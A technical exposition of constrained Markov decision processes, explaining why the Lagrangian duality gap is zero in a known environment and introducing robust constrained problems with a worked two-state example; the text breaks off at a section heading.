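# Zero duality gap in constrained Markov decision processes, and its loss under robustness

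## Constrained decisions, Lagrangians and worst-case environments

A constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. The decision-maker tries to maximize the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected totals of other rewards above fixed thresholds. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023) give average power in wireless sensor networks, queue stability and safe exploration as examples of what the thresholds can represent.

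The most common way to solve such a problem is to replace the hard limits with terms in the objective, one for each constraint, each with a non-negative weight. The weighted sum is called the Lagrangian, and maximising it is an ordinary unconstrained problem. For any choice of weights, the maximum is an upper bound on the return of every policy that satisfies the constraints, but even the lowest of these bounds may exceed the true optimum. The difference is the duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero in a known environment under mild conditions. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, argue that it can be positive when a policy is judged by its worst case over several possible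 environments.

### Policies, values and visitation distributions

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states and a set of actions, both finite here. At each time step $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ the decision-maker observes the state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and collects a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. The environment then moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s_t, a_t)$, where $P$ is called the transition kernel. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. The model also includes a starting distribution over states and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0, 1)$.

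A stationary policy $\pi$ chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with the same probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ at every visit. A history-dependent policy's action probabilities can also depend on all earlier states and actions. A mixed policy selects one policy at random before the start and follows it throughout. Unless stated otherwise, "policy" means a stationary policy.

The value of a policy is its expected discounted total of reward:

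$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots \big],$$

where the expectation averages over the starting state, the actions drawn from $\pi$ and the transitions drawn from $P$.

A reward of 1 at every step gives $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value exceeds this sum. The bound is 2 for $\gamma = 0.5$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

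The value of a policy need not be a concave function of its action probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a small example with two decisions in a row, where $x$ is the probability of the first action in one state and $y$ is its probability in the next. The value contains the product $xy$, and longer problems introduce products of higher order. As a result, averaging the action probabilities of two policies in each state need not give a policy whose value is the average of theirs.

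A change of variable removes this difficulty. The visitation distribution of a policy (many papers say "occupancy measure") records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries sum to one. One can picture a process that breaks off after each step with probability $1-\gamma$; then $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the chance that $(s,a)$ is the last pair before the end. (Grand-Clément leaves the factor out and speaks of state-action frequencies, which differ only in scale.) Exchanging the sum and the expectation in the definition of the value gives

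$$V(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

The value is therefore the inner product of the reward and the visitation distribution, up to a constant. It is linear in $d^{\pi}$, even though it can depend on $\pi$ in a complicated way. Because $d^{\pi}$ does not depend on the reward, a policy in a fixed environment has a single visitation distribution, which is used to compute both the objective and every constraint value in a constrained MDP.

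### The constrained problem and its dual

Let $r_0$ be the reward to maximise and $r_1, \dots, r_m$ the constraint rewards, with values $V_0, \dots, V_m$ and thresholds $c_1, \dots, c_m$. The constrained problem is

$$P^\star = \max_{\pi} V_0(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i(\pi) \ge c_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, m.$$

Its optimum $P^\star$ is the primal value, and a policy that meets all the constraints is feasible. The Lagrangian adds to the objective each constraint's slack, $V_i(\pi) - c_i$, times a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$:

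$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V_0(\pi) + \lambda_1 \big[ V_1(\pi) - c_1 \big] + \dots + \lambda_m \big[ V_m(\pi) - c_m \big].$$

A policy that falls short of a threshold pays a penalty in proportion to the shortfall, and one that overshoots earns a bonus.

In a known environment with fixed multipliers, the Lagrangian is the value of an ordinary MDP with the single reward $r_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i r_i$, minus a constant, so any standard method can maximise it. This makes it appealing in practice, but the multipliers still have to be chosen, and people often do this by hand. Paternain and colleagues point out that tuning them can be as hard as the learning problem itself, since no simple relation connects a multiplier to the constraint value of the resulting policy.

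The dual problem makes the choice systematic. Write $D(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi, \lambda)$ for the best Lagrangian value at given multipliers. The dual value is the lowest of these numbers, $D^\star = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} D(\lambda)$. It can never fall below the primal value, a fact known as weak duality, and the proof takes two lines:

1. For any feasible $\pi$ and any $\lambda \ge 0$, every term $\lambda_i (V_i(\pi) - c_i)$ is at least zero, so $V_0(\pi) \le L(\pi, \lambda) \le D(\lambda)$.
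2. Take the largest left-hand side over feasible policies and the smallest right-hand side over multipliers: $P^\star \le D^\star$.

Nothing in these lines is special to MDPs. The duality gap is $D^\star - P^\star$, and strong duality means that it is zero. (That is the order of subtraction in Paternain and colleagues. Ma and colleagues define the gap as primal minus dual, which reverses the sign.)

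The primal value has a second form that makes the relation between the two problems plainer. For a fixed policy, minimise the Lagrangian over the multipliers. If the policy violates a constraint, a growing multiplier drives the result to minus infinity; if it is feasible, zero multipliers are best and leave $V_0(\pi)$. So $P^\star = \max_\pi \min_\lambda L$, while $D^\star = \min_\lambda \max_\pi L$, and the gap is the cost of swapping the maximum and the minimum. The swap has one advantage that survives every complication: $D(\lambda)$ is a maximum of functions each linear in $\lambda$ apart from a constant, so it is convex. The dual problem is thus a convex minimisation with one variable per constraint, however badly the policies behave. (Evaluating $D(\lambda)$ can still be hard.)

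### The gap as a picture

With a single constraint, we can draw the duality gap in two dimensions. Each policy $\pi$ corresponds to a point, with its constraint value $V_1(\pi)$ on the horizontal axis and its objective value $V_0(\pi)$ on the vertical axis. These points form the attainable set. The feasible policies lie on or to the right of the vertical line at the threshold $c$.

The frontier is the curve whose height at a horizontal position $u$ is the best objective value among policies whose constraint value is at least $u$. The height never rises as $u$ increases, because the constraint gets stricter. At $c$, the height is the primal value. Written as a function of the shift in the threshold, the same curve is the perturbation function that Paternain and colleagues use in their proof.

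For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, points with equal Lagrangian values lie on a line of slope $-\lambda$. The slack is zero where this line crosses the threshold, so the height of the crossing is the Lagrangian value. Maximising over policies means sliding the line upwards until it touches the attainable set from above, and $D(\lambda)$ is the height at which this touching line crosses the threshold. Minimising over $\lambda$ to get the dual value means tilting the touching line until the crossing is as low as possible.

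A straight line that touches the attainable set from above passes over any dent in the frontier. The lowest crossing is therefore the height of the frontier's concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that never goes below the frontier. The duality gap is the vertical distance between the two curves at $c$, which is zero if the frontier is concave. Slides for Stanford CME 307, an optimisation course, show the same picture for minimisation, where the line touches the set from below.

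A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that only three policies exist and that the threshold is 5. (A real MDP has a continuum of stationary policies whenever it leaves any choice, but that makes no difference to the calculation.)

| Policy | Constraint value | Objective value | Lagrangian at λ = 0.5 | at λ = 1 | at λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
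| C | 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |

Policies B and C are feasible and B is better, so the primal value is 3. The highest Lagrangian values in the three columns are 7.5, 5 and 7.5, and no other multiplier brings the maximum below 5, so the dual value is 5 and the gap is 2. At the best multiplier, both A and C maximise the Lagrangian, but A violates the constraint and C earns nothing. B, the solution, does not maximise the Lagrangian at any multiplier. In the picture, B lies below the straight line from A to C. In a known environment, a mixed policy that chooses between A and C by a fair coin toss would average their values, giving the point (5, 5) on that line.

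The gap also depends on the threshold. If the threshold is moved to 0, policy A is feasible and optimal, and the primal and dual values are both 10, so there is no gap even though the dent remains.

Slater's condition holds when some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare, so that the attainable set extends strictly beyond the threshold. If it fails, the touching line might have to be vertical, which would require an infinite multiplier. The condition prevents this by making large multipliers give worse bounds. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and some policy clears the threshold by $\zeta > 0$. Then $D(\lambda)$ is at least $\lambda\zeta$, while $D(0)$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so any multiplier above $1/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$ gives a worse bound than a multiplier of zero.

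### When the transition kernel is uncertain

So far we have assumed that the kernel $P$ is known. In practice, $P$ is estimated from a finite record of transitions or built into a simulator, and the real environment differs from it. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a drone whose battery runs out because the training model was slightly inaccurate. A policy that met its battery constraint in the simulator can then violate it in flight.

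The robust approach replaces the single kernel by an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of kernels that remain plausible. Grand-Clément's simplest example contains every kernel whose probabilities all lie within some $\epsilon$ of the observed frequencies. The robust value of a policy is its lowest value over the set:

$$\widetilde V(\pi) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} V(\pi, P).$$

If the set is closed, as it is in the usual models, some kernel attains this minimum. Papers often describe the minimisation as the move of an adversary, or "Nature", who knows the policy and picks the worst kernel for it. Because the policy is chosen first, the worst kernel can change with the policy. It can also change with the reward.

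Calculating a robust value is hard for an arbitrary uncertainty set, so most work assumes that the set is rectangular. In an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, the transition probabilities of each state-action pair vary independently of all the others, so the set is a product of smaller sets $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$, one for each pair. In an $s$-rectangular set, the transition probabilities vary independently across states, but those for different actions in the same state may depend on each other.

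Another of Grand-Clément's examples shows the difference. From a state $s_0$, action $a_1$ leads to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad state with probability $1-p$, and action $a_2$ has these two probabilities reversed. Both states lead straight back to $s_0$, and only the good state gives a reward, which is 1. The value of $p$ is unknown but is either 0 or 1. The same $p$ governs both actions, so one always leads to the good state and the other always leads to the bad state. A policy that picks each action with probability one half therefore reaches the good state half the time in either case. Its robust value is $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, the best a stationary policy can do. This uncertainty set is $s$-rectangular. If we instead model the uncertainty with a larger, $(s,a)$-rectangular set, in which each action has its own unknown probability, the worst kernel sends both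 actions to the bad state and every policy has a robust value of zero.

In exchange it makes the worst case computable state by state. For an $(s,a)$-rectangular set the robust value from each starting state satisfies the recursion

$$\widetilde V(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) \Big( r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{q \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} q(s')\, \widetilde V(s') \Big),$$

in which each minimum involves a single state-action pair. Wang and colleagues even let the kernel change from one time step to the next, but with such sets this makes no difference, because a kernel that stays constant over time already attains the minimum.

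The robust constrained problem puts robust values in place of the ordinary ones:

$$\max_\pi \widetilde V_0(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \widetilde V_i(\pi) \ge c_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, m.$$

The problem minimises each value separately over the set of kernels, so the kernel that minimises the objective need not minimise the first constraint, and no single kernel has to attain all the minima. Under every kernel in the set, a feasible policy satisfies all the constraints and achieves an objective of at least $\widetilde V_0(\pi)$.

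The robust Lagrangian replaces $V_0$ and $V_i$ with $\widetilde V_0$ and $\widetilde V_i$. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) has the same expression for costs, with a separate maximum over kernels in each term. The two-line proof of weak duality still holds, since it used only the signs of the slacks and the multipliers. The picture also still applies, once the axes measure robust values.

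A robust value is still the inner product of a visitation distribution and the reward, divided by $1-\gamma$. This is the policy's ordinary visitation distribution under the kernel that is worst for that reward, and Wang and colleagues call it the robust visitation distribution. It depends on the reward, so the same policy may have one robust visitation distribution for the objective and another for the constraint.

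### A two-state system

Ma and colleagues built their example of a positive gap on a system that is always in either $s_0$ or $s_1$, where the agent can choose action $a_0$ or action $a_1$ at each step. The system starts in $s_0$ and is small enough that every quantity has a formula.

- In $s_0$, action $a_0$ stays in $s_0$ for certain.
- In $s_0$, action $a_1$ stays with probability $p$ and moves to $s_1$ with probability $1-p$.
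- In $s_1$, both actions lead back to $s_0$.

At each step, the objective reward is 1 in $s_0$ and 0 in $s_1$, while the constraint reward is 0 in $s_0$ and 1 in $s_1$. The action taken in $s_1$ has no effect, so we can describe a stationary policy by the probability $x$ of taking $a_1$ in $s_0$.

Both values are discounted counts of visits, $V_0$ to $s_0$ and $V_1$ to $s_1$, and two equations determine them. The system is always in one state or the other, so the counts add up to the discounted number of all steps:

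$$V_0 + V_1 = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

And every visit to $s_1$ comes one step after a visit to $s_0$. From $s_0$ the system moves to $s_1$ with probability $x(1-p)$, and the extra step costs a factor of $\gamma$:

$$V_1 = \gamma\, x(1-p)\, V_0.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $V_0 \big(1 + \gamma x(1-p)\big) = 1/(1-\gamma)$. Solving for $V_0$ and multiplying out the denominator yields

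$$V_0(x,p) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma + x(1-p)(\gamma - \gamma^2)}, \qquad V_1(x,p) = \frac{\gamma x(1-p)}{1-\gamma + x(1-p)(\gamma-\gamma^2)}.$$

For example, when $\gamma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.5$, a policy that never takes $a_1$ has $V_0 = 2$ and $V_1 = 0$, and one that always takes it has $V_0 = 1.6$ and $V_1 = 0.4$. Both pairs add up to 2, as they should.

The only uncertain quantity is $p$, which may lie anywhere between a lower bound $\underline{p}$ and an upper bound $\overline{p}$, both strictly between 0 and 1. Because this uncertainty touches a single state-action pair, the set is $(s,a)$-rectangular without further assumptions. For a threshold $c$ on the constraint value, the robust constrained problem is then a search over one number:

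$$\max_{0 \le x \le 1}\; \min_{\underline{p} \le p \le \overline{p}} V_0(x,p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{\underline{p} \le p \le \overline{p}} V_1(x,p) \ge c.$$

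## Why a known environment leaves no gap

The standard theorem on strong duality asks for a concave objective and concave constraint functions. If a problem has both, Slater's condition guarantees a zero gap. The two-state system above does not qualify, even when $p$ is known. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.5$ its two values become

$$V_0(x) = \frac{8}{4+x}, \qquad V_1(x) = \frac{2x}{4+x}.$$

The objective $V_0$ is strictly convex in $x$, but convex optimisation requires the objective of a maximisation to be concave. A policy that takes $a_1$ half the time earns $16/9 \approx 1.778$, which is less than 1.8, the average of $V_0(0) = 2$ and $V_0(1) = 1.6$. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the joint search for a policy and a multiplier as a non-convex game because values need not be concave in the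 policy.

The gap is zero even though the textbook theorem does not apply to policies. We can prove this by optimising over visitation distributions, because every value is linear in them. The proof requires the set of visitation distributions to be convex, and we must be able to find a policy that produces any given distribution in the set.

### The flow equations

Write $\mu(s)$ for the probability of starting in state $s$. Every visitation distribution $d$ is non-negative and satisfies one equation for each state $s'$:

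$$\sum_a d(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, d(s,a).$$

These are the flow equations. The left side is the total weight on $s'$. On the right, the first term is the weight from starting in $s'$, and the second is the weight that flows in from all state-action pairs, multiplied by $\gamma$ because it arrives one step later.

The flow equations follow from the definition of $d$. The probability of being in $s'$ at time $t+1$ is the sum, over all pairs $(s,a)$, of the probability of $(s,a)$ at time $t$ times $P(s' \mid s,a)$. Multiplying by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t+1}$, summing over $t$ and adding the term for time zero gives the equation for $s'$. This holds however the policy picks its actions, so $d$ satisfies the flow equations for history-dependent and mixed policies too. We also don't need a separate condition that the entries of $d$ sum to one, because adding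 up the equations over all $s'$ shows that their total $T$ satisfies $T = (1-\gamma) + \gamma T$, so $T = 1$.

The converse takes a little more work. Suppose that some non-negative $d$ solves the flow equations, and let $d(s) = \sum_a d(s,a)$ be its total in state $s$. Define a stationary policy by dividing:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{d(s)}.$$

If a state's total is zero, the division is undefined, but any choice of action will do there because the policy never reaches that state, as *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out.

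It remains to check that $\pi$ really produces $d$. Substituting $d(s,a) = d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$ into the flow equations leaves a linear system with one unknown per state:

$$d(s') = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a).$$

The state frequencies of $\pi$ also solve this system, which has only one solution. Subtracting one solution from another cancels the starting term, so their difference equals $\gamma$ times the result of applying the transition probabilities to it once. Applying them cannot increase the sum of absolute values, so that sum is at most $\gamma$ times itself. Since $\gamma < 1$, the sum must be zero, and the two solutions are equal.

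The flow equations therefore describe the achievable visitation distributions exactly. The equations are linear, so their non-negative solutions form a polytope (a bounded set with flat faces), and every weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) gives the corresponding equations for episodes of fixed length, with one equation per state and time step and no discounting.

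### What averaging does to a policy

Averaging two visitation distributions and then dividing by each state's total gives a different policy from averaging the two policies directly, as the two-state system shows. In each state, the new action probabilities are an average of the old ones, with each policy weighted in proportion to how often it visits that state.

| Policy | Weight on $s_0$ with $a_0$ | Weight on $s_0$ with $a_1$ | Weight on $s_1$ | $V_0$ | $V_1$ |
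|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $x = 1$ | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| $x = 4/9$ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| $x = 1/2$ | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 1.778 | 0.222 |

The row for $x = 4/9$ is the exact average of the two rows above it. Its total in $s_0$ is 0.9, of which 0.4 falls on $a_1$, so $x = 0.4/0.9 = 4/9$. This is below one half because the policy $x = 1$ spends less time in $s_0$ than the policy $x = 0$ does, and so contributes less to the average there.

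A mixed policy that tosses a fair coin at the start of each run to choose between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ has the same visitation distribution. Its runs are different, since half of them never leave $s_0$ and in the other half the policy tries to leave at every visit, but this does not affect expected discounted totals.

The same holds for any policy, including one that remembers the past or randomises before the start. Its visitation distribution solves the flow equations, so dividing by the state totals gives a stationary policy with the same objective and constraint values. In a known environment, memory and initial randomisation therefore offer no advantage over stationary policies. *A Convex Analytic Approach to Markov Decision Processes* (Borkar, 1988) proved this equivalence for countably many states.

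*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact for a decision-maker who sees only noisy observations of the state. It builds a finite constrained MDP whose states are short windows of recent observations and actions. Because rewards and transitions in this model depend only on the current window, any policy, even one that uses the full record, has the same visitation distribution as some stationary policy on windows. If old observations lose their influence at a steady rate, the values in the window model are close to those in the original problem.

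### The linear programme

With visitation distributions as the variables, the constrained problem reads

$$\max_{d \ge 0}\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r_0(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r_i(s,a) \ge c_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,m,$$

together with the flow equations. The objective and all the constraints are linear in $d$, so this is a linear programme. Papers on constrained MDPs usually credit it to Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, cite three results from that book: stationary policies suffice, the programme is equivalent to the original problem, and dividing an optimal $d$ by its state totals gives an optimal policy.

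The starting distribution $\mu$ appears in the flow equations, and the best policy can depend on it, as Ding and colleagues note. By contrast, Borkar showed that in the unconstrained discounted problem a single stationary policy is optimal from every start.

Every linear programme has a dual programme, and the two have the same optimal value whenever the first has a feasible solution and a finite optimum. We still have to connect that dual to the Lagrangian, because linear programming duality also puts a variable on each flow equation, while the Lagrangian penalises only the thresholds. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity* sets out both programmes. In the notation used here, the dual is

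$$\min_{W,\;\lambda \ge 0}\; \sum_s \mu(s)\, W(s) - \sum_i \lambda_i c_i$$

subject to, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

$$W(s) \ge r_0(s,a) + \sum_i \lambda_i r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, W(s').$$

For fixed multipliers, the inequality makes $W(s)$ at least the combined reward $r_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i r_i$ of any action plus the expected discounted $W$ at the next state. Applying this repeatedly shows that $W(s)$ is at least the value, under the combined reward, of every policy started in $s$. The optimal value function itself satisfies all the inequalities, so it is the smallest $W$ allowed. With this $W$, the dual objective is the highest value under the combined reward minus $\sum_i \lambda_i c_i$, which is $D(\lambda)$. Minimising over $\lambda$ gives the dual value $D^\star$.

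This completes a proof for finite states and actions. If some policy is feasible, the linear programme has a solution, and its optimum is finite because rewards are bounded. Hence $P^\star = D^\star$.

A linear programme solves the problem outright, but Bai and colleagues note that it requires the transition probabilities, which a learner in a realistic setting does not have. A Lagrangian method can work from sampled transitions, since at fixed multipliers it only has to solve an ordinary MDP. Because $P^\star = D^\star$, switching to the Lagrangian does not change the optimal value.

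### The two-state system with a known kernel

In the two-state system the discounted counts add up to 2, so every policy's values $(V_1, V_0)$ lie on the line $V_0 = 2 - V_1$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $V_1$ rises from 0 to 0.4. The attainable set is therefore the straight segment from $(0, 2)$ to $(0.4, 1.6)$, even though both values are nonlinear functions of $x$.

With the threshold at $c = 0.2$, the constraint $2x/(4+x) \ge 0.2$ holds when $x \ge 4/9$. The objective falls as $x$ grows, so $x = 4/9$ is optimal and the primal value is 1.8.

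For the dual, substitute $V_0 = 2 - V_1$ into the Lagrangian:

$$L = 2 - V_1 + \lambda (V_1 - 0.2) = 2 - 0.2\lambda + (\lambda - 1)\, V_1.$$

For $\lambda < 1$ the maximum is at $V_1 = 0$ and equals $2 - 0.2\lambda$, which is above 1.8. For $\lambda > 1$ the maximum is at $V_1 = 0.4$ and equals $1.6 + 0.2\lambda$, again above 1.8. At $\lambda = 1$ both expressions equal 1.8, so the dual value is 1.8 and the gap is zero. (At this multiplier the last term vanishes and every policy maximises the Lagrangian, a complication for anyone who wants a policy as well as a value.)

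The dual linear programme gives the same number. At $\lambda = 1$ the combined reward is 1 in both states, so $W = 2$ in each and the dual objective is $2 - 0.2 = 1.8$.

### The general proof

Paternain and colleagues allow the states and actions to form compact subsets of Euclidean space, so there may be infinitely many of each and the finite linear programme is no longer available. Their theorem assumes that the rewards are bounded and that Slater's condition holds, and concludes that $P^\star = D^\star$. The proof works with the perturbation function, written here as

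$$F(\xi) = \max_\pi V_0(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i(\pi) \ge c_i + \xi_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, m,$$

so that $F(0) = P^\star$. Most of the work goes into showing that $F$ is concave:

1. Take two shifts $\xi^1$ and $\xi^2$ and a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. If no policy can meet the thresholds under one of the shifts, $F$ is minus infinity there and the concavity inequality holds trivially.
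2. Otherwise let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be optimal policies for the two shifts, with visitation distributions $d_1$ and $d_2$.
3. The set of visitation distributions is convex, so some policy $\pi_w$ has the visitation distribution $w\, d_1 + (1-w)\, d_2$.
4. Values are linear in the visitation distribution, so $V_i(\pi_w) = w V_i(\pi_1) + (1-w) V_i(\pi_2)$ for the objective and for every constraint.
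5. Therefore $\pi_w$ meets the thresholds shifted by $w \xi^1 + (1-w) \xi^2$, and its objective value is $w F(\xi^1) + (1-w) F(\xi^2)$. The best policy for that shift does at least as well, and this is the concavity inequality.

With a continuum of states, the sums over states in the definition of a value become integrals. The proof assumes bounded rewards to justify exchanging the infinite sum over time with the integral.

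The argument depends mainly on step 3, for which Paternain and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that the set is convex and compact. Borkar proves such a result without counting equations. He first shows that the probability laws of entire trajectories, taken over all policies including history-dependent ones, form a convex set, because a mixture of two laws is the law of a third policy, which at each step picks actions with the conditional probabilities that the mixture implies. He then shows that every policy has the same visitation distribution as some stationary policy, defined by the conditional distribution of the action given the state, which replaces the division used above. Together, these two facts imply that the visitation distributions of stationary policies form a convex set.

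Borkar's theorem covers countably many states with compact action sets. Paternain and colleagues' setting needs a more general result, because a compact subset of Euclidean space can have uncountably many points. Bhatt and Borkar (1996), in *Occupation measures for controlled Markov processes*, treat processes on Polish spaces, a large class that includes Euclidean space and its closed subsets. They too obtain a closed convex set, and characterise it as the solutions of a linear equation. The finite case is still more secure, because one can check every step by hand.

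### From a concave frontier to a zero gap

The last step is what Paternain and colleagues call the Fenchel–Moreau proposition: if $F$ is concave and Slater's condition holds, then strong duality holds. They quote it as a known result, but the reason is short. We can compute $D(\lambda)$ by choosing a shift first and a policy second:

$$D(\lambda) = \max_\xi \Big( F(\xi) + \sum_i \lambda_i \xi_i \Big).$$

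This is valid because a policy's own slacks are the largest shifts it can meet, and with non-negative multipliers a smaller shift never gives a larger value. Rearranging gives $F(\xi) \le D(\lambda) - \sum_i \lambda_i \xi_i$ for every $\xi$. The right-hand side is a plane that lies on or above the graph of $F$ and has height $D(\lambda)$ at $\xi = 0$. This plane extends the touching line of the earlier picture to several constraints, and the dual value is the lowest such height over all non-negative $\lambda$.

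By the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, a concave function equals the lower envelope of the planes above it, provided the function has no downward jumps at the edge of its domain. Slater's condition rules out such a jump at $\xi = 0$. If some policy strictly exceeds every threshold, the problem stays feasible under all small shifts, so zero lies in the interior of the region where $F$ is finite, and a finite concave function is continuous in the interior of its domain. Hence the lowest plane at zero has height $F(0)$, and $D^\star = P^\star$. *Duality via conjugacy* similarly analyses minimisation problems that need not be convex, expressing the gap through the convex closure of the optimal value as a function of the perturbation.

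### Is Slater's condition allowed here?

When Paternain and colleagues submitted the paper to NeurIPS in 2019, one reviewer objected to the use of Slater's condition. The condition is usually applied to problems with convex constraints, and they had described theirs as non-convex. In the convex setting, the condition already implies a zero gap, so the theorem seemed to the reviewer to assume its own conclusion. The reviewer also had little intuition for which rewards would satisfy the condition.

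The reply to the review clarified the assumptions. The reviewer then agreed that Paternain and colleagues had proved something non-trivial, but still considered the existence of a feasible policy a strong assumption, presumably because a user can set the thresholds freely.

The three-policy example from the previous section shows that the argument is not circular. Policy C exceeds the threshold of 5 by 5, so Slater's condition holds, yet the gap is 2. The condition requires only that some policy satisfy the constraint with slack, which is meaningful whether or not the problem is convex. The gap closes because the frontier is concave, and that concavity comes from the visitation distributions.

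At least when there is only one constraint, one can check the condition without relying on intuition. Ding and colleagues observe that it is enough to solve an unconstrained MDP with the constraint reward as its objective. If the best attainable value exceeds the threshold, the condition holds. In the two-state system the best value is 0.4, so the condition holds for every threshold below 0.4.

Steps 4 and 5 still work when the constraints are not bounds on values, as long as the objective and constraints are concave functions of the visitation distribution and inequalities replace the equalities. For instance, a limit on how unevenly a policy spreads its visits could take this form.

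The duality gap was a familiar question in the older literature on Markov decision processes, though a second reviewer knew of no other work on constrained reinforcement learning that mentioned it. Altman had already shown in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that the primal and dual linear programmes have no gap under suitable conditions. Later papers nonetheless tend to cite the 2019 theorem. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), for example, cites it and restates it for episodes of fixed length using the polytope of visitation distributions.

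### What Slater's condition adds

The finite proof needed only a feasible policy, not Slater's condition. The two-state system with the threshold at 0.4 fails that condition, because only $x = 1$ is feasible and it meets the constraint with equality. The primal value is 1.6, and the Lagrangian is $2 - 0.4\lambda + (\lambda - 1) V_1$. Its maximum is $2 - 0.4\lambda$ for $\lambda < 1$, which exceeds 1.6, and 1.6 for every $\lambda \ge 1$. So the gap is zero, but the set of optimal multipliers, $[1, \infty)$, is unbounded.

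With infinitely many actions, there may be no optimal multiplier. Suppose the actions in a single decision are the points $(u, v)$ of the unit disc, the objective is $v$ and the constraint is $u \ge 1$. The only feasible action is $(1, 0)$, so the primal value is 0. At multiplier $\lambda$, the best Lagrangian value is $\sqrt{1+\lambda^2} - \lambda$, which is about 0.41 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.05 at $\lambda = 10$. This value approaches 0 as $\lambda$ grows but stays positive at every finite $\lambda$, because the frontier is vertical at its end and no finite multiplier matches its slope there. In a finite MDP, the frontier consists of finitely many straight pieces, so a finite optimal multiplier always exists.

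Under Slater's condition neither of these things can happen. Let $\bar\pi$ be a policy that clears a single threshold by $\zeta > 0$, and let $\lambda^\star$ be an optimal multiplier. The Lagrangian value of $\bar\pi$ cannot exceed the maximum $D(\lambda^\star)$, which equals $P^\star$ by strong duality. So $V_0(\bar\pi) + \lambda^\star \zeta \le P^\star$, and

$$\lambda^\star \le \frac{P^\star - V_0(\bar\pi)}{\zeta}.$$

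Ding and colleagues state this bound and strong duality as separate parts of the same lemma. In the two-state system with threshold 0.2, the policy $x = 1$ can serve as $\bar\pi$. It has a margin of 0.2 and an objective value of 1.6, so the bound is $(1.8 - 1.6)/0.2 = 1$, which equals the optimal multiplier. The cruder bound $1/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$, which does not depend on the objective values, is 10.

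Such a bound confines the search for the multiplier to a known interval. Zaccaria and colleagues use the interval from 0 to $2/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$, whose upper end is twice the crude bound.

They also use the multiplier to measure how sensitive the optimal value is to the threshold. At $\lambda^\star$, the plane inequality above implies that loosening the threshold by $\varepsilon$ raises the optimal value by at most $\lambda^\star \varepsilon$. Replacing the full history with a short window introduces an error in the constraint value, which acts like a small shift in the threshold, and the bound on $\lambda^\star$ limits how much that shift can affect the optimal value. If the best policy clears the threshold only narrowly, $\zeta$ is small and the guarantee is weak, even though the duality gap is still zero.

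## What a zero gap does not guarantee

A zero duality gap means only that the primal and dual values are equal. The best multiplier gives the highest value a feasible policy can reach, but one still has to find a policy that reaches it. The proof also allowed every stationary policy, whereas engineers often have to use a smaller class, such as deterministic rules or neural networks of a fixed size. Both issues arise even when the environment is fully known.

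### Ties at the best multiplier

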